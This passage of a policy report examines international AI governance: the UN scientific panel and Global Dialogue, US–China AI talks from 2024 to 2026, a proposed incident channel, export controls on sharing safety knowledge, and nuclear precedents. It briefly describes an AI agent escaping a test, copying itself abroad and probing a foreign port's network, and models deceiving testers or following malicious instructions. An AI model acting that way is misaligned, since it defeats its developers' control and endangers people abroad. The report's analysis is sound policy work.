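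The panel's members affirm only broad agreement with its report and need not endorse every point. The panel relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for several of its main claims, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly in this field. The panel cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on single subjects between its annual reports. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

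### What governments said in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This may be because most delegations came from countries that could not train a frontier model. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent.

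Guterres opened with safety, asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to *Setting the Scene*, a United Nations transcript of the session.

The United States took part well below ministerial level, sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. A month earlier, a State Department official had said that Washington opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). That phrase could cover fraud and cyberattacks, but it is less clear whether it covers a loss of control that has not yet harmed anyone.

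Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, gave the European Union's statement. According to Tanner and colleagues, he argued that governments need to start from trustworthy evidence provided by independent scientists, and warned them against a "race to the bottom". This made the EU the panel's main defender among the large powers.

China emphasised development. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the Chinese representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Stokel-Walker reports that China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for a jointly built global industry at the ITU's summit, held in the same week as the Dialogue. In Shanghai ten days after Geneva, President Xi Jinping presented a new Chinese-led organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Kremlin, had signed the founding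 agreement for Russia the day before.

The delegations in Geneva did not negotiate a joint text. Instead the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks
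- gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment and cooperation
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system
- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to meet

None of the four is about weapons, severe misuse or loss of control, although the panel had presented its warnings to the same delegates. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

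The most useful exchanges were probably in the safety session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents before the next Dialogue. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys explained why even shared terms are hard to agree on. His firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks, but the matches failed on the details. "Transparency" in an ISO standard means that a model should be explainable, whereas in EU law it means keeping logs and other evidence. A Japanese adviser was more hopeful because a comparison of the G7's code of conduct with a Southeast Asian framework had found far more overlap than gaps.

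The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Assembly has authorised no session after that, while the panel has a three-year term.

### Three bodies outside the Assembly

Governments at the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, which China attended and Russia did not, commissioned the International AI Safety Report to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, named advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD did so for the second, in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition and had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). *TIME* reported that the United States, whose companies build most of the systems the report describes,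 had declined to back this edition. China remained involved, so the report still spans the blocs.

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later they dropped the word "safety" from its name. At the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which they had run mainly to compare their methods. China founded its own counterpart institute in 2025 but is not a member of the network. Singapore comes closest to connecting the two, because it belongs to the network and also hosts Chinese researchers at its own meetings.

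China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, though Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. No Western country signed. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had ratified the agreement, as Mchunu (2026)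 reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. The spokesman said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in poorer countries. China still has to get the organisation running.

| Body | United States | China | Russia | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Two members, but the government voted against it | Two members | One member | A preliminary review of the evidence |
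| International AI Safety Report | Backed the first edition, not the second | Named an adviser | Absent | Two full reviews of the evidence |
| Network of institutes | Founding member | Absent | Absent | Joint tests of models |
| WAICO | Absent | Founder and host | Founding member | A founding agreement |

The UN panel is thus the only one of the four with people from all three powers. The network belongs to the United States and its partners, and WAICO to China and countries that want Chinese help, but a country can join groups on both sides. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. A country that builds no frontier models has good reason to accept what both sides offer.

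### Breadth, depth and consent

The Dialogue's summary was bland while the panel's members wrote of catastrophe, because different people had to consent to each text. The Dialogue's size does not explain the contrast, since the panel is nearly as diverse. Scientists who speak for themselves can agree on an alarming sentence that their governments would have struck out. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summaries line by line. This is slow and softens the wording, but a government finds it hard to disown a text its own delegates approved. No government has approved the AI panel's findings, and the US government rejects the panel itself.

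Narrow membership helps a body get access to unreleased models. The American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. None of these companies is likely to give the same access to a panel with Chinese and Russian members. The UN panel notes that outsiders can check a closed model for signs of dishonesty only if they can see its internal workings. A review of published research can show that testing is weak, but not whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

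Yet one side's technical expertise does not produce findings that the other side accepts. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on one of them were on average twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well be right, but Beijing had little reason to accept them from a rival that was using them to promote its own industry.

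The panel's main strength is keeping experts from rival blocs in contact. Its American, Chinese and Russian members are due to work together until 2029, regardless of what their governments do, whereas the Dialogue may bring delegates together only once more. No body in the table has produced a common rule for both blocs. WAICO could eventually write rules for its own members, but these would help little with frontier AI unless they bound Chinese laboratories.

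None of these bodies can pass on a warning either, because they have no duty to report and no office like the IAEA's emergency centre. The experts and officials whom Tanner and colleagues convened in July doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

The panel could still help to combine technical depth with broad membership, even though it may not run tests of its own. If the network's institutes and their Chinese counterpart each tested the same openly published model and released their methods and scores, the panel could compare the results in one of its short briefs, explain where they differ and say which method held up better. Neither side would have to join the other's organisation, and the United States would not have to withdraw its objection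 to the panel.

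## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

While the UN was setting up its scientific panel, the American and Chinese governments had no regular bilateral talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and did not hold another session until September 2026. Those 28 months are the best available test of whether technical bodies can keep rivals talking about AI risk when their governments are not.

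### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the Geneva talks in November 2023, when both were in California for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum's summit. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

One problem was that Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's science and industry ministries, internet regulator and planning commission had only supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to its earlier climate talks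 with Washington, which were partly meant to steady the whole relationship. The Americans wanted a specialised discussion of risk, but China's diplomats could not explain how Chinese laboratories test their models, and the American experts had no authority to discuss the wider relationship.

Biden and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest agreements, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The United States had already adopted the same position for its forces in 2022, so it gave up little by agreeing.

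The Geneva talks and the State Department post behind them did not continue after the change of administration in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found it "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Beijing seems to have been more willing to talk. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, but no dialogue followed.

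### How the talks resumed

The US government changed its position in spring 2026, after Anthropic released details of Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and that officials attributed the discussions to alarm over Mythos in both capitals. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to open intergovernmental talks on AI.

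Some former American officials had to make the case for the talks at home, arguing that they would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who know very little.

The first session was attached to trade talks on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI at a bank's headquarters in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low, and the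 consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended a few days later with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs in two places. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

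The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump made clear he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Did the November session take place?

The public record does not settle whether the promised US–China exchange on AI took place. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said in a speech that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Neither the official Chinese account of the meeting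 nor Bessent's television interview the next day mentions a separate session on AI, an exchange of test methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the Americans may count the presidents' meeting itself as the promised exchange.

The one new result Bessent reported was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing confirms it, the agreement would extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to conventional war. It would also go further than either government had been willing to go in a larger forum. In February 2026, about 35 governments signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in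 Spain, but the United States and China did not.

The pledge is much weaker than the Lima one, though, because only one side has described it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication on AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention weapons. Bessent's wording is loose. He spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, and he did not say what involvement means. The word could cover both an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds and one who studies each target for an hour. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

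The meeting went ahead despite new American chip controls that week and a spying scandal around the head of Nvidia. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What kept going in the gap

Americans and Chinese continued to meet in several places between the Geneva session and the Beijing summit. The table shows whether they discussed severe AI risk in each place and whether the 2026 agreements contain anything similar.

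| Forum | Did they discuss severe AI risk? | Possible trace in the 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yes, as the main subject | The 2024 Venice statement asked for emergency agreements between national authorities |
| Brookings–Tsinghua series | Yes, chiefly military AI | Human control of military decisions |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, as experts reviewing evidence | None visible |
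| ITU study groups and the ISO/IEC committee | Not directly; they worked on benchmarks, vocabulary and management | None visible, though pre-release testing is a related subject |
| UN General Assembly | Hardly; its texts dealt mostly with development | None visible |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, but its first report came after the Beijing summit | None visible |

People discussed the worst dangers of AI in forums where they spoke only for themselves. Delegates speaking for governments in the ITU and the UN General Assembly kept to less sensitive subjects. In 2024, China co-sponsored a US resolution in the Assembly on trustworthy AI systems, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Neither resolution covers the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

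The technical route kept up contact during the gap in official talks, and the scientists' reports and statements supplied some shared facts, but it gave no warning of Mythos. When the model appeared, Beijing had no official AI channel for asking Washington what it could do or who had access to it. The scientists could have asked each other, but few would have known much more than the public, and those who did would not have been free to discuss it.

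A UN effort on cyberattacks came closer to providing warning. In 2023 governments agreed to set up a directory of officials to contact about a serious cyber incident. It opened in May 2024, the same month as the Geneva talks, and more than a hundred states have since named contacts. The directory covers attacks on computer networks and was not designed for an AI system acting on its own, but it shows that the UN can create a warning arrangement while the United States, China and Russia are at odds.

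### Who restarted the talks

Leaders and trade negotiators appear to have restarted the talks. The discussions began in the weeks before a presidential visit and produced agreements at summits. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Bessent said the new dialogue started on Trump's instructions. Berkowitz reports that Bessent himself pressed for the incident channel in the September talks. No one has published evidence that a scientist, a standards committee or a UN body asked either president to resume. Experts had been calling for cooperation throughout the gap in talks, and the change in 2026 was a company's announcement of a frightening model.

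It is harder to say where the agenda came from. Experts had proposed all three of its main items before governments adopted them: an incident channel, tests before release and human control of military decisions. This is the order that Peter Haas's theory predicts. But each item also has a source inside government:

- Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the officials who spoke of "reviving" talks on an emergency channel in 2026 were presumably not hearing of the idea for the first time.
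- The American government was already testing some companies' models before release.
- Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima.

There is some sign that unofficial experts influence the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a Chinese official involved in the negotiations, a former OpenAI engineer and core participants in Track II talks before publishing *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November session might cover. But those conversations took place after the September agreement, so they could not have influenced it. Drafts of the agreement, or the memos that Track II participants sent to officials beforehand, would help show whether unofficial experts influenced it, but neither side has released them.

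The talks resumed in a hurry, with a text of a few sentences, which fits a political decision that borrowed ideas already in circulation. I would read this differently if they had resumed in a quiet month with a detailed text on testing.

The way the talks restarted gives functionalists some support, though that support doesn't come from a technical body. Bessent and He had been negotiating over tariffs since spring 2025, and when their governments needed somewhere to discuss AI, they used those meetings. Cooperation spread from one subject to another, as Mitrany expected. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng.

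### What the incident channel still lacks

So far the channel is only a promise. Neither government has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz notes. Public statements do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). To these open questions Yuyuan Tantian adds the deadlines for reporting and the consequences for a side that fails to report.

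A technical body could help most with setting thresholds. WHO faced a similar problem with disease outbreaks and addressed it with four yes-or-no questions in the International Health Regulations. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread across borders? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? A government that answers yes to any two must notify WHO.

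The questions in an AI version might be whether a system acted outside its developer's control, whether it could kill people or disable essential services, whether it could reach computers abroad, and whether the other government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent broke out of a test, copied itself to rented servers in Singapore and started probing a Chinese port's network, the answer to at least three questions would be yes, and Washington would have to alert Beijing before anyone knew whether damage would follow. If the agent had only deleted a customer's files in Ohio, the answer to at most one would be yes, and Washington would not have to alert Beijing.

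Experts could test such questions without using secret information. American and Chinese specialists could each rate the same fifty past incidents, then compare the cases on which they disagreed. An ITU focus group, the ISO/IEC committee or the scientists' dialogues could run the exercise. Governments would still have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

Only the two governments can supply the staff to answer calls, because whoever answers must be able to reach someone with authority. A telephone line alone is not enough. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical body could keep an up-to-date list of contacts, as the UN does for cyber incidents, and check that they reply.

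A technical body could draft a format for alerts between the two governments and organise rehearsals, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents under the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl. But it could not make companies report incidents to their governments in time. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give network operators only hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. An American company could therefore obey the law and still report too late for the US government to warn China.

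No technical body can impose the penalty that Yuyuan Tantian asks for. If one side hides an incident, the other can only complain or stop reporting its own incidents.

### Weak agencies as well as distrust

Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to how it was staffed. It gives bureaucratic capacity more weight than distrust, the usual explanation for the limited results of US–China talks. On this view, governments can agree at a summit and then fail to follow through because no office has the people, expertise and mandate to do so.

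Neither country kept the same lead agency for two sessions in a row. In 2024 the White House security staff and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry led for China. In 2026 the Treasury led for the United States, and trade officials led for China. The US government's expertise in testing models is in the Commerce Department, and China's is spread across several institutes. A Chinese official involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had put off specific questions until November because time was very short in September.

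In an earlier example, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to set up a hotline and regular ministerial meetings on cybercrime. The Trump administration replaced them in 2017 with a new dialogue, which soon lapsed.

But limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The Trump team of early 2025 did not want the dialogue, and a well-staffed office would have had to obey. Distrust also affects staffing, because a ministry that expects the other side to collect intelligence will not send its best engineers. Limited capacity better explains what happens after leaders agree. A permanent office could have resumed the Geneva talks in weeks, with staff who remembered what the Chinese side had said there. Technical bodies have such offices, and the IAEA's safeguards staff and the ITU's radio specialists keep their jobs when a president changes. That continuity is a large part of what those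 bodies could offer a dialogue that has to start again every few years.

Yuyuan Tantian also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could build trust with China first while Washington moves slowly. California has reporting rules that could be compared with China's, and large AI companies are based there. But it cannot represent the United States, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

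### Two governments and everyone else

Trump publicly rejected international control of AI around the time he agreed to the dialogue with Xi. The two positions are consistent because Trump objects to bodies in which other countries can outvote the United States, and a bilateral channel has no votes. Washington can also leave the dialogue at any time without notice.

China officially opposes closed, exclusive groups on AI. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised such groups on 16 November when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and called AI the common property of humanity, according to China News Service. Yuyuan Tantian lists letting more countries be heard among the aims of the US–China dialogue. Yet the incident channel, which China agreed to without apparent difficulty, includes only the two countries.

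Multilateral bodies will probably play a supporting role. The United States is unlikely to let the ITU or the UN run the US–China channel or write its rules, but American and Chinese officials could copy a definition or reporting form that one of these bodies had already developed, without crediting it. Because such a contribution would be easy to overlook, the bodies have a reason to keep their drafts.

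Other countries also need the information shared through the channel. If a Chinese open-weight model or an American agent disabled hospitals in Brazil, the US and China might warn each other without telling Brazil. WHO and the IAEA both pass a member's alert on to other countries at risk. The September agreement contains no such duty, and a body that includes Brazil would be the natural place to add one.

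## What rivals can share: export controls and safety knowledge

American and Chinese officials can exchange methods for testing AI models, as Bessent expected them to, because their governments can authorise it. Company engineers on standards committees and professors at scientists' dialogues have to find out for themselves what the law lets them tell a colleague from a rival country. Some subjects are legal to discuss but still risky, because a method for making a model safer may help a rival make a stronger one.

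### When a conversation counts as an export

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a person "releases" technology by explaining it to a foreigner, in speech or writing, or by letting a foreigner inspect equipment that reveals it. An American engineer who explains a controlled method of making chips to a Chinese colleague in Geneva has exported it to China. The same conversation in California would be a "deemed export" to China, because the rules go by the listener's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

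Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology and on who receives it. Much everyday technology falls into a catch-all category called EAR99, which Americans can share with most people in China. But they generally need a licence to share even this with an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. In 2025 the department added Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders have signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. An American participant therefore has to be more careful about sharing technology with these leaders than with a professor from Tsinghua.

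Export controls do not cover published information, or a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference with the intention of publishing it. Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, is also exempt until the researchers or their employer decide to keep the results private. A scientist can talk to anyone about a published paper on how models deceive their testers, but may need a licence to share a company's confidential report on the same subject. The table shows how these rules apply to an American who talks to an engineer from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

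| What the American shares | Under the export rules |
|---|---|
| A method from a published paper | Free to share |
| A draft paper, sent to the engineer as a journal reviewer | Free to share if the author intends to publish it |
| An unpublished low-level method, while they draft a standard for publication | Free to share |
| The same method over dinner, to help Huawei with a product | Needs a licence |
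| How to make an advanced AI chip, while they draft a standard | Needs a licence |

Chinese participants face legal limits too. China restricts exports of some AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users, and its 2024 state secrets law protects "work secrets", a loosely defined class of official information. Chinese engineers who are unsure what these rules cover will probably say less than the law allows.

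### How Huawei emptied some seats

Standards work is exempt because export controls had driven American companies out of meetings. When the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, Huawei's engineers were active in the bodies that write mobile-phone standards. Within a week the department issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working with Huawei on 5G standards, according to its account in the Federal Register (2024).

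Other organisations had to guess what the listing meant for them. At the end of May the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes journals and maintains the Wi-Fi standard, told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. The China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with one of the IEEE's branches, and a Peking University professor resigned from IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the ban a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified that Huawei employees could review papers.

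In June 2020 the department replaced the temporary licence with a rule for Huawei and 114 affiliates. Americans could share low-level technology with them to develop or revise a standard, but disclosures for commercial purposes were still controlled, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020). The rule did not help much, because listed organisations other than Huawei also sent people to the same meetings and participants often did not know who employed whom. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

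A second rule, in September 2022, covered many more listed organisations. Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that advises standards bodies, thought the rule gave them virtually everything they had asked for. But it left out more than 400 organisations that the department had listed under other provisions, and one standards participant expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. Private technical conversations outside standards work would probably still need a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*.

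In July 2024 the department stopped applying the regulations to standards work that meets two conditions, regardless of who takes part. First, the technology must be classified as EAR99, be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or be one of a few specified types, mostly related to encryption. Second, the work must concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. The department reasoned that losing American influence over standards was a threat to national security that "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. The rule was still in force in August 2026, with some satellite technology added.

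An American engineer can therefore explain an ordinary test method to a Huawei engineer while they draft an AI benchmark at the ITU. Advanced chip technology remains controlled even there, which would complicate any standard for building verification into chips. Since 2022 the exemption has not required the work to take place in a recognised standards organisation. Under the rule's wording, a scientists' dialogue that drafted a testing guideline for publication might also qualify. Its members could then legally share more than if they discussed the same method informally, though the organisers would need a lawyer to confirm this.

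Organisers sometimes exclude people when the law does not require it. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, published a handbook that made paper submissions subject to US sanctions, which effectively barred Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Two days later the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS had linked to a government page that covered more restrictions than it had to follow, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports. It corrected the text, but Chinese scientists had already begun a boycott. A new AI testing group could avoid a similar mistake by getting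 written advice from the Commerce and Treasury departments before its first meeting.

### When the United States helped rivals secure their weapons

Washington has already faced the question of how much safety knowledge to share with a rival in the case of nuclear weapons. A state wants its enemy's weapons to be safe from accidents and thieves, but explaining how to secure them may reveal how its own weapons work or make the enemy's more usable. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, compared four cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

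In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without a code. John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described them in a speech in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. Bucknall and colleagues cite Ding's finding that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Once Soviet engineers had the idea, they could build their own version.

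From the mid-1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on securing warheads and nuclear material. The work required specialists to visit guarded sites and discuss weaknesses in their protection. Some of them already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

The United States did not share the locks in the other two cases. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in them in the 1990s, but by then the locks were so closely integrated with the warhead that explaining them could expose the warhead's design. Contacts between the two countries' laboratories ended after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Pakistan received American money and equipment for guarding its arsenal after 2001, but not the locks. Pakistani officers also worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their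 weapons.

Ding explains the difference by the technology's complexity and how much the two sides trust each other. Enemies can share a simple idea. But as Hatz summarises it, sharing complex safety technologies requires a lot of trust, because it takes close technical cooperation that risks exposing sensitive information on both sides.

Four cases cannot rule out other explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help states other than the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons, and American lawyers could read that as covering locks on Pakistan's weapons. Russia in the 1990s was poor and friendly, whereas China was a rising power caught up in a spying scandal. Trust is also hard to measure separately from cooperation, which is often the best evidence of it. But good relations do not easily explain the Soviet case, which supports Ding's view that simplicity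 matters.

American and Chinese experts later found that nuclear security required less trust, because they could discuss thieves and terrorists without giving each other access to their arsenals. Brandt and Hecker (2023) report in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that a Stanford University programme worked with Chinese nuclear agencies from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as protecting nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. They credit the cooperation to long relationships between the two countries' scientists. Rivalry later derailed the official work, but in July 2026 Chinese and American experts still met to discuss nuclear security at a centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

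Some AI safety ideas resemble the early locks. An American can tell a Chinese tester to remove a model's refusals before measuring what information it can produce, and the tester can do the rest alone. Checking a model's internal workings for signs of deception is more like the work with Russia, because specialists would have to examine each other's models together.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

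Bucknall and colleagues set out to judge which areas of AI safety research rivals could share. The 22 contributors worked by argument and did not run an experiment. They began with four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- it could advance the most capable and dangerous AI everywhere
- it could help a rival catch up with the leader
- it could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid
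- it could let a hostile participant do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

Research on verification is a good candidate for sharing because it usually confirms a claim that both sides already know. An inspector who checks whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset learns much less than one who asks what data the company used. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what members could learn, letting them photograph each other's territory from the air only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Checking hardware is riskier, because an inspector in a data centre may also notice how its owners protect it. A participant could also plant a weakness in a jointly built checking tool and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

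Shared protocols, such as written procedures and best practices, are relatively low-risk on all four counts. They mostly record what the participants already know, and writing them requires no access to anyone's model. They could cover a common definition of an AI incident, rules for who reports what to whom, and general standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such work can become political, and states may push for standards that favour their own companies, though Bucknall and colleagues consider this the exception.

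Shared computers and software are riskier because people can use them for other purposes. A computing cluster that Chinese and American researchers built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Either side would gain less of an advantage if both could use the cluster and see what the other was doing. Software that only runs and records tests carries less risk, and Britain and Singapore already publish such software.

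Evaluations of what models can do are also difficult to share, because good testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use the same methods. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later put that instruction into products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives a target to anyone who wants to build that ability. Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer concerns.

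The paper says cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations is harder, not that rivals should avoid it. It also does not compare the benefits of the four areas. This is an important gap, because protocols are safe largely because they write down what everyone knows, which is also why they may add little. Yoshua Bengio and two staff members of the Safe AI Forum are among the authors, so the group was probably inclined to look for possible cooperation.

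Bessent proposed exchanging test methods, which falls in an area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as hard. Officials may think it worth the risk because they want to know what the other side's models can do. If the exchange goes ahead, its terms will show whether rivals can separate test methods from techniques that improve a model's performance.

### The case against sharing

Opponents of cooperation have good reason to doubt that safety can be separated from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began as a way to make models follow human wishes. It also helped turn erratic text generators into products that millions of people use. Militaries want reliable models too, so a technique that stops a model from ignoring instructions would also make it a better weapon.

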